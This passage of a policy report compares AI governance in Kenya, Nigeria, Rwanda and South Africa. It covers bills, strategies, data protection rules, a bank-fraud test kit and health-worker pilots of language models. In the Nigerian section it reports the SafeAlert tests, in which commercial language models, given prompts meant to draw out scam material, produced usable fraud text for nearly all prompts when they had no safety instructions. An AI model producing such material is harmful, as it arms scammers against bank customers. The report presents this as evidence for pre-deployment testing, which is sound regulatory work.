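The Bill's heaviest penalty is a fine of KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. It applies, for example, to anyone who deploys a high-risk system without the required risk assessment. Failing to make the required disclosures carries a fine of up to KSh 1 million or six months in prison. Directors who knew of a company's offence and did not exercise due diligence are also guilty. Breaking the five-year rule on records is not a listed offence, so any sanction would have to be an administrative fine from the Commissioner.

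Clause 35 would turn soft law into hard law by making it a crime to contravene the Commissioner's ethical guidelines if bias, discrimination or harm results. Oraro describes these guidelines as non-binding good practice, and the Commissioner would publish them without a vote in Parliament.

The Bill has several drafting errors that a committee could easily correct. The penalty provisions refer to offences under clause 34, which is about public bodies, but the offences are in clause 35. The Bill also defines a "user" as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by it, and then requires the user to provide a right to human intervention. Read literally, this would require a loan applicant rejected by an AI system to provide that right to himself.

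The Bill takes its structure from the EU AI Act and adapts some of the content. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes it as borrowing heavily from the EU Act, and its risk classes support that description. But the Bill's provisions on farming and job losses go beyond the EU Act, which does not list farming as a high-risk sector or impose a general duty to assess job losses. The clauses on county governments and on fake images of real people also respond to Kenyan politics.

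### Where the Bill stands

The Senate published the Bill on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April. A week before that reading, senators stressed the urgency of enacting it, according to the *Hansard Summary*, a digest of debates by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo. After the first reading, the Bill went to the committee on information and communication technology, which took public comments until 5 May, according to Ngugi's *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (2026). In August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) listed it at the second reading stage, with no recorded vote.

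On 16 October, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Kenyan Senate committee had rejected the AI Bill. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill because it thought a national policy should come first.

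The decision belongs to the full Senate, so the Bill has not formally failed, but its prospects are poor. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* explains that the National Assembly would also have to consider it because it concerns county governments. Bills normally lapse when a parliament ends, and Kenya votes in August 2027.

### Objections and replies

The committee's main complaint was that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds this reasonable, since Kenyan AI firms are mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. But some of the alarm rests on a misreading, as Ngugi describes fines based on a percentage of turnover and a separate AI Authority, neither of which is in the Bill. Oraro's lawyers judged the actual penalties proportionate.

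The bill's penalties would fall more heavily on Kenyans than on large foreign firms. A $39,000 fine would hardly affect a large American developer but would put a Nairobi founder out of business, and the threat of prison is realistic only for people who live in Kenya. Raising the fines for large firms and reserving prison for deliberate harm would address most of this problem.

Law firms focus on the disclosure duty. Bowmans says applying it to every system, whatever the risk, is arguably disproportionate. Oraro makes the same point about small businesses in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), giving the example of a shop that uses mobile accounting software. The lawyers have the better argument, because even if a two-line notice would satisfy the clause, an owner who forgot it would still have committed a crime. Parliament could limit the duty to high-risk systems and to chatbots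 that people might mistake for humans.

Another worry is that Kenya is copying rules made for richer countries. The Standard's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it* gives the example of a university student caught by regulation meant for billion-dollar companies. The Bill exempts personal, non-professional use of AI and provides for supervised trials of new products, but its rules would apply to the student once they launched a product. The worry is stronger when it concerns capacity, because the EU can draw on regulators in 27 countries, whereas Kenya would start with one new office and no budget.

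Bowmans also questions the breadth of the Commissioner's powers, and Oraro expects overlap with the Data Protection Commissioner. The Bill offers some protection by requiring the Commissioner to act fairly under the Constitution and allowing the Commissioner to delegate powers to existing regulators. The appeals system offers less protection because the Commissioner's office would set up the body that hears complaints against the office's decisions.

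Supporters argue that the harm from waiting falls on people outside the industry. Monyango, in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, wants institutions to answer for decisions on hiring, loans and insurance, whatever software they use. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) treats the lack of responsive regulation as a limit on adoption, contrary to the committee's view. Neither side has much Kenyan evidence on whether rules would slow adoption or speed it up.

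The committee's argument for a policy first is consistent with the government's own strategy, which put a policy and soft regulation before an Act. The argument would be more persuasive if the policy had a date. Without one, Kenya will probably keep its strategy, add a second non-binding document, and leave the harder cases to general statutes such as the Data Protection Act.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

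In a hypothetical case, a county-run public hospital wants software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. A foreign company made the software and trained it mostly on patients from other continents.

Under the strategy alone, a public hospital buying AI software to detect tuberculosis should carry out an ethical impact assessment, which the government promised to make "mandatory" for public bodies. The assessment will not be legally required until a regulation or binding circular imposes it. The ministry is also supposed to write guidelines on buying AI, and procurement officers may be pressed to prefer a Kenyan product, which could be better or worse at detecting the disease. If the hospital skips the assessment and nobody notices, there are no consequences. If the software misses a patient's tuberculosis, the patient can sue for negligence or complain about the handling of personal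 data, but has no claim under the strategy. The promised requirement covers only the public sector, so it would not apply to a private hospital.

If Parliament had instead passed the Bill and the minister had issued the regulations, the tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because health is on the list of critical sectors. The hospital and the company would have to assess risks and human rights effects before the first scan. A careful risk assessment would test the software on X-rays from local patients, which is probably the greatest safety gain in the Bill. If the tool might replace radiographers, the hospital and the company would have to assess that too.

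The hospital would then have to tell patients that software helps read their scans, and a qualified person would need the power to override it. The hospital could store its own X-rays and results for five years, but it would need a contract term requiring the company to keep the training records. The company would send the Commissioner an annual compliance report, and the tool would go on a public register.

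The Commissioner must review assessments of public-sector systems, but the Bill does not require the hospital to wait for that review, so it could start using the tool once it had completed its own assessment. If it started without any risk assessment, it would face the KSh 5 million fine, and a manager who knew could go to prison. The foreign company would be equally liable, but enforcing the law against it would be much harder, so in practice the hospital's best protection would be the contract it negotiated before it paid.

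If Parliament passed the Bill but the minister never issued the regulations, little would change for the hospital. It would have to explain the software to patients, but whether it had to test the software first would depend on a definition of high risk that nobody had written.

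## Nigeria's AI strategy and its regulators

Nigeria, like Kenya, has a non-binding AI strategy and AI bills that its parliament has not passed. However, some of its regulators already have powers that cover AI, mainly the data protection commission and the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN). Either could take action against a Nigerian company that uses AI badly.

### From workshop to final text

The communications ministry held a four-day workshop in April 2024, released a draft that August and launched the strategy in Lagos in April 2025, according to *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (Ozibo, 2025). The final text, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) of the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), came out that September and covers 2025 to 2029. NCAIR is a government body set up in 2020.

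According to Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026), the minister, Bosun Tijani, was still expecting the National Assembly to approve the strategy in March 2026, six months after its publication. A ministry can follow its own strategy without such a vote.

The strategy has three aims: economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. The OECD's database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), lists five supporting pillars: infrastructure, a wider AI ecosystem, adoption across the economy, responsible AI, and governance. Unlike the African Union's text, the strategy has numerical targets. The government wants at least 70 per cent of the workforce aged 16 to 35 to have AI skills, and half of them to be women. It expects this to cut unemployment by five percentage points. That is hard to believe, since the 2024 draft also warned that AI could destroy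 jobs faster than Nigeria creates them.

The list of contributors has 151 entries, most of them from universities and Nigerian organisations. Seven are from Huawei, five each from Meta and Microsoft, and only one from the data protection regulator. Being listed does not prove influence, but the August 2024 draft, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (FMCIDE, 2024), contains one clear sign of it. The ministry took four recommendations as guidance for Nigeria from a report by Google, which sells cloud services, and the first was to adopt "cloud-first" policies everywhere.

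### Bodies and money

Nigeria has most of the bodies meant to promote AI but few of those meant to check it. NCAIR sits under the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the ministry's technology policy. In February 2025 the government announced a National AI Trust of ten AI experts and ministers. A network called the Nigeria AI Collective supports implementation.

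The strategy also provides for an AI Ethics Expert Group and an independent regulator that could review how organisations use AI and settle disputes. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, found that the government had not yet set up the proposed governance bodies. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* asks who could force an organisation to disclose how its system performs, and who would hear an appeal when the government itself runs the system. The Trust might take on some of these roles, but it would need explicit powers.

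The strategy's other weak point is funding. The funding section of the 2024 draft had a heading but no text. After the launch, Techsoma, a technology news site, still found no detailed timelines or funding mechanisms. Balogun, a BusinessDay journalist, reported that Nigeria was implementing its strategy impressively but had committed too little money.

NCAIR's *Two Years of Nigeria’s National AI Strategy* (2026), the government's own tally, lists ₦12 billion (under $10 million) for research clusters, a ₦100 million fund with Google, and grants to 45 researchers and start-ups. The ₦12 billion is for research on the digital economy, not only on AI. The tally also lists six home-grown language models and 6,000 hours of recorded speech, which could matter a good deal for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo speakers. At least one entry did not result from the strategy, a prize that Data Science Nigeria, a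 non-profit, won in 2024 before the ministry had released even a draft.

### The risk assessment framework

Nigeria does not yet have a working framework for assessing AI risk. The strategy lists risks and includes a commitment to write a National AI Risk Management Framework with procedures for finding, assessing and reducing them.

The list has four categories of risk. Economic risks include job losses, and ethical risks include systems whose goals diverge from people's values. Societal risks include a widening gap between those who have AI and those who do not. The fourth category covers faults in the model itself, such as bad data or poor accuracy. The 2024 draft divides 25 risks among these categories and plots them by probability and impact, each on a scale from 0 to 5. It gives no method or data for the scores and sets no threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

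These scores are for AI in general, so a bank could not use them to rate a particular product. Only the drafting team has a role in the scoring, and a high score creates no duties.

The draft also rates six threats to the strategy itself, and shows more clearly how it reached these ratings. It rates a funding shortfall as a "high" risk, based on medium likelihood and high impact, and proposes raising more money from public and private sources. Only "ethical concerns" got the top rating, "extreme". The draft defines this threat as public distrust of AI caused by bias and privacy violations, so it treats a biased system as a problem here because it puts people off AI. The remedies include ethical principles, clear regulation and publicity campaigns to build trust, but none has a deadline or a responsible agency.

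There is no public record of a ministry, regulator or company rating an AI system with this framework. According to the OECD's entry, an evaluation of the strategy is planned but has not happened.

Most of the strategy's material on risk comes from abroad. The categories come largely from the consultancy PwC, the model faults from a KPMG survey of executives, and the recommended method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As a result, the same list includes existential risk and "unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment), which is a concern for a company's finance department. *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways in Nigeria National AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Streamsowers & Köhn (SSKOHN), praises the strategy's local relevance and its identification of risks, though one of the firm's lawyers contributed to the strategy.

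The NIST method is the most useful part because a company can apply it now. It is voluntary, as it is in the United States, and has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results).

### What already binds companies

The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 is the most important hard law for AI users. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone. An organisation that uses such decisions must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

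The data protection commission's implementing directive, in force since September 2025, goes further. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) sets out its main duties. Organisations must assess the effect on people's data before high-risk processing, which includes profiling and automated decisions. Those that deploy AI must build in safeguards, try the tool in a low-risk setting first, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. The commission's April 2026 slides, *Ethics Regulation and Responsible AI in Nigeria* (NCS, 2026), add a wider AI impact assessment that covers ethics as well as privacy.

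The central bank's rules are narrower but more demanding. Its standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems require banks, payment companies and mobile-money operators to install software that checks customers, monitors transactions and detects fraud. An independent party must validate the AI models every year for accuracy, fairness, bias and "drift" (loss of accuracy as conditions change). Banks have 18 months to comply and other institutions have 24. Buza and Taha date the standards to June 2025, and Uduimoh and colleagues to 10 March 2026. The later date is probably when they took effect, because Buza and Taha give the final deadline as March 2028, which is 24 months after it.

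Rules for the securities market are weaker. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that financial and capital-market regulators expect company boards to oversee algorithmic decisions and model risk. Boards usually leave this to their audit or risk committees, and Nigeria's corporate governance code is soft law. This expectation gives investors less to rely on than the central bank's annual validation.

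Some other rules apply to particular users of AI. Since February 2025 federal bodies have needed NITDA's clearance to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more. The telecoms regulator planned to require internet providers, from August 2026, to give notice before using AI to manage networks or deal with customers. But in July the ministry told regulators to hold back on digital platform issues while it prepared a common policy. Consumer protection law applies whether or not a company uses AI, and Nigerian regulators have penalised foreign technology firms under general statutes.

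### The bills

IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the House of Representatives merged earlier AI proposals in December 2024 and that more bills followed in 2025. Separately, the Senate voted in November 2026 for closer supervision of large financial technology companies, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known stage |
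|---|---|---|
| National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | Set duties for AI developers and users, with NITDA as regulator | Disputed; no report of passage by early December 2026 |
| National AI Regulatory Authority Bill (HB 1810) | Create a central AI regulator | Merged with related bills for second reading, December 2024 |
| National AI Commission Bill (SB 731) | Create a separate AI commission | Introduced in the Senate, February 2025 |
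| Nigerian AI Bill (HB 2567) | Regulate the development and use of AI | Introduced in the House, October 2025 |
| Fintech supervision bill (SB 959) | Let the central bank designate and supervise the largest fintechs | Passed by the Senate, 10 November 2026 |

The first three would give the main job to three different bodies, which helps to explain why none has become law.

The digital economy bill is the furthest developed, though its exact stage is unclear. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reports that Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, announced in July 2026 that the bill had reached third reading and would become law within weeks. Buza and Taha, whose information also runs to July 2026, record only a first reading in each chamber in July 2024. Five months after Salisu's announcement, there is still no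 sign that the President has signed the bill.

The National Assembly's published text has 58 pages, while Salisu described 78, so the AI chapter may have changed. The published text defines an "artificial intelligence agent" as any person or public body that develops, supplies or operates an AI system for use in Nigeria, including from abroad. These agents would have to manage risks, explain their systems to the people affected, reduce bias, keep records and allow human oversight where rights are at stake. How much they must do depends on the risk and on their technical and economic capacity, a concession to small firms that most of the duties in Kenya's Bill lack.

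With the minister's approval, NITDA could issue regulations sorting systems into risk classes, but it would not have to. Salisu spoke of four or five categories, so a later version may name them. NITDA could also demand audits, suspend dangerous systems and order compensation. The maximum penalty would be ₦10 million (roughly $7,000) or 2 per cent of the offender's annual revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. This is better than Kenya's flat fines, because a large foreign company could be fined more than a start-up. However, NITDA would not be the independent body that the strategy promised, because it would have to follow the minister's policy directions while policing government departments that use AI.

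### A lender buys a credit-scoring model

A digital lender in Lagos might want software to decide who gets a small loan. A foreign company sells a model, developed with data from borrowers in other countries, that predicts repayment from phone and payment records.

A private lender in Nigeria does not need anyone's permission to buy an AI system, because the clearance rule of the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) covers only federal bodies and the national AI strategy creates no duties for private companies.

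The Data Protection Act applies because the model profiles people and makes decisions about them. Before launch, the lender must write an impact assessment and try the model in a low-risk setting. However, the directive doesn't specify what the trial should measure, so the model could pass a trial that measures the wrong thing. For example, a trial might include 1,000 people who would repay their loans, of whom 800 have salaries and 200 are market traders. If the model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the salaried applicants (40 people) and half of the traders (100 people), the overall error rate is 14 per cent, which might look tolerable. The lender would notice the difference only if it checked each group separately.

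After launch, a trader whom the software rejects can ask for a human to review the decision, but she first has to know that software made it. If an employee clicks "approve" on every rejection, the lender may argue that the software did not decide alone, which makes her right to a review harder to use.

Under the central bank's standards, a lender that holds a central bank licence will have to get its fraud detection software independently validated every year, but not the software that decides who can borrow. By contrast, as Uduimoh and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk and expressly excludes fraud detection from that category. Nigeria's choice makes sense for a regulator worried about money laundering, but it does little for borrowers.

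Neither of the main pending bills would settle the matter. The fintech supervision bill would cover only companies large enough to threaten the financial system, which excludes a small lender. The digital economy bill would cover both the lender and the foreign developer, but NITDA would still have to decide how risky credit scoring is and what tests to require.

### Testing before deployment

To close part of this gap, Uduimoh and colleagues propose that the central bank require a test report before any financial firm uses AI to detect fraud or screen customer messages. They argue that the bank could do so under its money-laundering rules, without a new statute.

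SafeAlert is a kit built to show what such a test might find. It contains 150 messages in the style of Nigerian bank alerts and scams, and 160 prompts meant to get a model to write fraudulent material. Six commercial language models each went through it three times, with no instructions, with general safety instructions, and with instructions that named Nigerian banks and common local frauds.

Without instructions, two of the models, Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, flagged more than 80 per cent of the genuine bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent. General instructions cut this to 45.5 and 39.4 per cent respectively. With the Nigerian instructions, both models flagged 48.5 per cent, more than with the general ones. Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged only 6.1 per cent of genuine messages but missed about a quarter of the scams. On the writing test, Mistral Small produced usable fraud material for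 99.4 per cent of the prompts without instructions and 3.1 per cent with general ones.

The last result matters most for regulators. The same model can look reckless or safe depending on a paragraph of instructions, so a certificate for the model alone would mean little, and the test has to cover the system as the lender will run it.

The experiment has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They wrote the messages themselves, in English only, although Nigerian scammers also use Pidgin. One person scored all 2,880 answers to the fraud prompts. There were only 66 genuine messages, so the gap between Llama's 6.1 per cent and the 9.1 per cent of the next best model, Grok 3 Mini, is two messages. The scoring also seems to penalise caution. Calling a genuine message "suspicious" counts as an error, and calling a scam "suspicious" appears to count as a miss. This is probably how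 Qwen 2.5 flagged 59 per cent of the genuine messages but caught none of the scams. All six models are old by December 2026 standards, though a small fintech might well still use a cheap one.

The proposal has three levels. The lowest requires accuracy tests on local messages. The middle level adds tests of whether the model will write fraudulent material, and the highest adds all three sets of instructions and a check by an outside party. Fraud detection would have to meet the highest level, while simpler customer tools would have to meet the lowest.

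Uduimoh and colleagues overstate the lack of Nigerian rules, since their review omits the data protection directive, which requires testing before deployment. They are right on the narrower point that no Nigerian regulator has specified what a financial firm must test. They also stress that their experiment cost less than $2.50 in fees to the model providers. That figure excludes the cost of writing the messages and paying an expert to check them, but a regulator could pay for this work once for the whole industry.

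Extending the idea to the Lagos lender would take more work. An expert can usually tell whether a bank alert is genuine, but a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so even careful monitoring after launch cannot show how many good borrowers it lost. Old loan records help a little, but they include only people whom the lender's previous method accepted. A better test would be to give small loans to a random sample of applicants whom the model rejects and see how many repay. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, and few lenders will run the test unless a regulator insists.

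The proposal also needs a pass mark and a rule for retesting when a foreign supplier updates its model. The central bank should keep some test messages secret, because SafeAlert's message set is public and a supplier could tune its model to pass.

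## Rwanda's AI policy

Rwanda has no AI statute either, but its government can push a policy through more easily than Kenya's or Nigeria's because the country has about 14 million people, one dominant party, and a short chain of command from the Cabinet to village clinics. The Cabinet approved a non-binding national AI policy in April 2023. iAfrica calls it the first comprehensive AI policy in Africa, but that is true only if Mauritius's 2018 strategy is not counted.

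### Priority areas and timetable

The Ministry of ICT and Innovation wrote *The National AI Policy* (2023) with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), whose remit includes telecoms. They had support from GIZ, the German agency that also helped Kenya, from The Future Society, a non-profit, and from the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a Kigali centre in a World Economic Forum network.

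The policy has six priority areas. Skills, computing infrastructure and data are the "enablers", and public-sector adoption and private-sector adoption are the "accelerators". Ethical guidelines are the only "safeguard".

The ministry spread about 75 activities over five financial years, from 2023/24 to 2027/28. Each activity has a lead institution, and the full plan also includes budgets. Kenya's strategy has neither. Because Rwanda's plan names the lead institutions, a senator can ask one why its task is late. The indicators are less useful because most are counts, such as the number of professionals trained or AI systems in government, with no target.

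An opinion article by Moses Mugisha, *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), defends the policy's emphasis on training on the grounds that regulators must understand AI before they can write rules for it. Mugisha says that roughly 70 per cent of the policy's substance concerns skills, but only 21 of its 75 listed activities come under that heading, and adding every workshop and training course from the other areas brings the total to about 31. The argument is still sensible, but it doesn't explain what should protect people while the regulators learn.

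### RURA's ethical guidelines

Mugisha lists five principles behind the policy: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics, and the fifth requires that people be able to understand how a system reaches its results.

RURA's task was to turn such principles into *Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, which cover risks from a system's design to its use. Under the plan, RURA would promote the guidelines, bring other regulators together to write versions for their own sectors, and run supervised trials of new products. It would consult industry and the public every year and issue a new version of the guidelines every three years. Ministries would add AI ethics to the duties of their digital offices.

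It is unclear whether the guidelines have been published. The policy presents them as published, but The New Times' *UNESCO's 10 ethics on Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* quotes a UNESCO specialist who described them as still to be published.

### How the government can make the policy bite

Rwanda's AI policy is non-binding, but it is harder for ministries to ignore because the Cabinet that approved it also controls their budgets, projects and suppliers. Ministries and districts also work to yearly performance contracts, known as *imihigo*. Officials have more reason to care about a target in these contracts than a statement in the policy, but it is unconfirmed whether the contracts include AI targets.

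Much of the money for Rwanda's AI policy so far is foreign. The Gates Foundation first committed $7.5 million over three years to a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which C4IR hosts. *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (The New Times, 2025) reports that the sum had reached $17.5 million by October 2025. This is a lot for a small country, and it helps carry out the policy in a way that a treasury promise might not. It also gives the foundation, which is American, a say in which parts of the policy happen first.

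The hub's five flagship projects cover telemedicine, forecasting demand for medicines, ultrasound scans for pregnant women, farming advice and marking primary school tests. The state provides the service or sets the terms in all these sectors, so a minister can extend a successful pilot without persuading hundreds of private firms.

Rwanda Medical Supply, the state-owned company that buys medicines for public health facilities, would use the forecasting tool to compare prices, assess suppliers and avoid shortages. If it adopts the tool, almost every public clinic will depend on the forecasts without having chosen the tool, and a bad forecast would affect them all.

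Under the policy, the government is also to write general guidelines on buying AI for public bodies, then train procurement staff to use them when they evaluate products. Separate guidelines would reward bidders for sharing data from public projects, including telecoms licences and data centres. Such conditions would bind any supplier that wants the contract.

### What Rwanda had built by late 2026

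| Plan in the 2023 policy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Office in the ministry, in the first year | Working by 2024; a new national agency is taking over its tasks |
| Public-private taskforce on data sharing | Cabinet approved a data-sharing policy in May 2025; the taskforce's part in it is unconfirmed |
| Guidelines and training for buying AI | Unconfirmed |
| Yearly AI readiness index | A framework exists, but no published results track progress over time |
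| Five national AI projects | The Scaling Hub also has five; whether they are the ones the policy meant is unconfirmed |

The Responsible AI Office was to coordinate the policy, promote responsible AI and evaluate the results. In 2024 a ministry technologist told The New Times, in an article that allAfrica republished, that an AI office was in place. On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet approved a separate National Artificial Intelligence Agency to do this work on a larger scale, and on 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three of its senior officials, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports.

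The data-sharing policy is the clearest case of soft law producing enforceable obligations. It requires public institutions to sign legally binding agreements before they exchange data, according to the Kenyan research centre CIPIT (2026). Officials had been unsure whether the data protection law allowed them to share data at all. The policy separates personal data, which that law still governs, from other government records.

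The hub's first applications were due in 2026, but CIPIT concluded in July that the public record did not yet show how much effect Rwanda's framework was having. UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) lists scarce advanced talent, fragmented data and high computing costs as the main constraints. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, named similar constraints when she announced the agency. The ministry had identified the same problems in 2023, so the policy has not removed them in three years.

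### A pilot with community health workers

The policy commits the government to improving public services through pilots, and healthcare is one of its priority sectors. The best-documented example is an attempt to support community health workers with language models. Rwanda has about 60,000 of these workers. They are often a village's first point of care and usually have little clinical training. They follow a fixed decision tree, which about 1,500 of them could use on a government smartphone app by December 2024.

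In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) first tested language models away from patients. Their team included staff from C4IR and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which runs the community health programme. They asked 101 workers in four districts to describe typical cases aloud in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and to ask a question about each. Nurses removed unusable recordings, leaving 5,609 questions. Five language models answered them, as did Rwandan doctors and senior nurses. Experts then scored the answers to about 500 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

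Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. Gemini-2 beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points. When the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still beat the clinicians, while the fifth, Meditron, gave unusable answers.

Answer length probably explains some of the gap. The clinicians wrote briefly and lost marks for leaving out important information, and the evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers. A worker attending to a sick child might not share that preference. The researchers had also trained the workers to describe each case fully and to record in a quiet place, so the models received clearer and more complete questions than they would in everyday use.

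A doctor's answer cost $5.43 and a model's less than half a cent, but having an expert check one answer cost $9.17. If every worker asked one question each working day, or about 15 million a year, checking 1 per cent of the answers at that price would cost about $1.4 million a year. That is affordable but substantial, and a project budget that covers only the model will leave it out.

The second step moved to real consultations. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record 800 visits by 100 workers in two districts. Software transcribes and translates each recording, and the researchers anonymise the text. GPT-4 then suggests whether to refer the patient, what the illness might be and how to treat it. Panels of three doctors judge both the model's decision and the worker's.

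The safeguards are good:

- The national ethics committee approved the study.
- Patients give written consent, and those who refuse get the same care.
- The model's answers play no part in treatment, so a mistake cannot hurt anyone.
- Workers follow up after five days, and again after fourteen if symptoms persist.

Some of these choices also limit what the study can show. It leaves out emergencies, where a wrong referral decision matters most. The doctors' main judgment rests on the transcript alone, so both the model and the panel will miss any symptom the worker never asked about. Because the model plays no part in treatment, the study cannot show whether patients would do better with it. The results were due in late 2025, but their publication is unconfirmed.

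In January 2026 the government announced tests of AI tools in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). The clinics are part of a $50 million programme of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. Officials promise that the tools will only support trained staff, who will make the final decisions, according to Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics*. That safeguard depends on staff having time to question the tools' output, and Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number. No results are public yet.

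The 5,609 questions could be more useful than the scores because all five models are old. The health ministry would have a substantive purchasing rule if it tested every bidder on a secret sample of such questions in Kinyarwanda.

### Promoter and supervisor

The new agency's mandate covers AI adoption, investment and commercialisation as well as ethics and safety. Critics have long objected to giving one body both kinds of role. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

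The ministry measures progress in public services by the number of AI systems that government bodies adopt, and none of the policy's published indicators counts complaints, accidents or systems withdrawn. Officials whom the Cabinet judges by adoption therefore have a reason to keep weak pilots running. The three appointments in October were for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The head of operations, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the Scaling Hub, so he may now have to help assess projects that he launched.

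In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, Ingabire says Rwanda's difficulty is carrying out its plans. She says several institutions work on AI but none has a mandate to lead, and that "readiness is not the same as delivery". She adds that the agency will not replace C4IR, which keeps its role in policy, governance and regulatory experiments.

The minister has a good case for a coordinating body, but that body doesn't also need to handle safety. C4IR is a poor counterweight too, because it sits under her ministry and hosts the Scaling Hub. It also helped shape the data protection law, according to the ministry's page *Artificial Intelligence Background*. In other countries, independent criticism might make up for some of this, but Rwandan newspapers and campaigners seldom confront the government. Rwanda could cheaply improve oversight by leaving safety reviews to a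 body with no adoption targets and publishing the evaluation of every public pilot, including those that failed.

### The data protection law

Law No 058/2021 of October 2021, which protects personal data and privacy, sets the firmest limit on all of this. Organisations had until 15 October 2023 to comply. According to CIPIT, anyone who handles the personal data of people in Rwanda, even from abroad, must process it lawfully, fairly and openly and register with the National Cyber Security Authority. They also need the authority's permission to store the data outside the country.

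The last rule matters most for AI, since Rwanda will usually rent models that run on foreign servers. If a clinic's software sends patients' records to a company that stores them overseas, the company's promise to keep them safe is not enough. Removing names may not exempt the records from the law either, because in a small village an age, a pregnancy and a rare illness can together identify someone.

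The law governs only data, so a ministry could comply with every rule and still buy software that gives bad advice. The supervisor is a government body, and to block a project that the President supports, it would have to refuse permission to another part of the state.

The government has planned to revise its 2016 ICT law to cover AI. The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework* describes a revision that would add ethical guidelines, transparency requirements and accountability for AI, and redefine the roles of RURA and other regulators. In July 2026, CIPIT still listed the 2016 law as the one in force.

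Banks face more specific expectations. The central bank's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions*, issued in June 2026, require an impact assessment before a financial institution deploys a high-risk system. They also call for an inventory of AI systems, model validation and continuous monitoring. Banks have good reason to comply, since the central bank licenses them. The guidelines are broader than Nigeria's standards, which cover only anti-money-laundering software.

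## Corporate governance codes and the duties of boards

South African companies get much of their guidance on AI from King V, the code of a private association of directors, while Rwanda's banks get theirs from the central bank that licenses them. King V covers AI in a few dense paragraphs, which courts cannot enforce directly. These paragraphs matter because the stock exchange requires listed companies to report on the code, and because judges have sometimes measured directors' conduct against earlier editions.

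### Who writes King V and whom it covers

The Institute of Directors in South Africa publishes the code with the King Committee, an expert panel named after the former judge Mervin King. King V is the fifth edition since 1994. It replaced King IV (2016), which acknowledged rapid technological change but had little detail on machine learning, according to Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025).

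The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) refers to "governing bodies" as well as boards because it is meant for organisations of every type and size, including schools, charities and banks. Its 13 principles apply to all of them, and each principle has a set of recommended practices that an organisation may scale to its size, complexity, ownership and impact. King IV came with supplements for particular sectors, but the law firm Werksmans (2025) notes that King V has none. A village savings cooperative and the country's largest bank are therefore covered by the same paragraph on AI, and each decides how much of it is proportionate.

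King V's reporting rule is "apply and explain". An organisation that claims to follow the code must apply all 13 principles and explain any recommended practice it has changed or left out. The board then gives its opinion on whether this has produced an ethical culture, good performance, prudent control and legitimacy. It must do so on a standard form, the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025), which it approves, publishes on the organisation's website and reviews at least once a year. An organisation that does not claim to follow King V need not do any of this unless another rule requires it.

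### How a voluntary code acquires force

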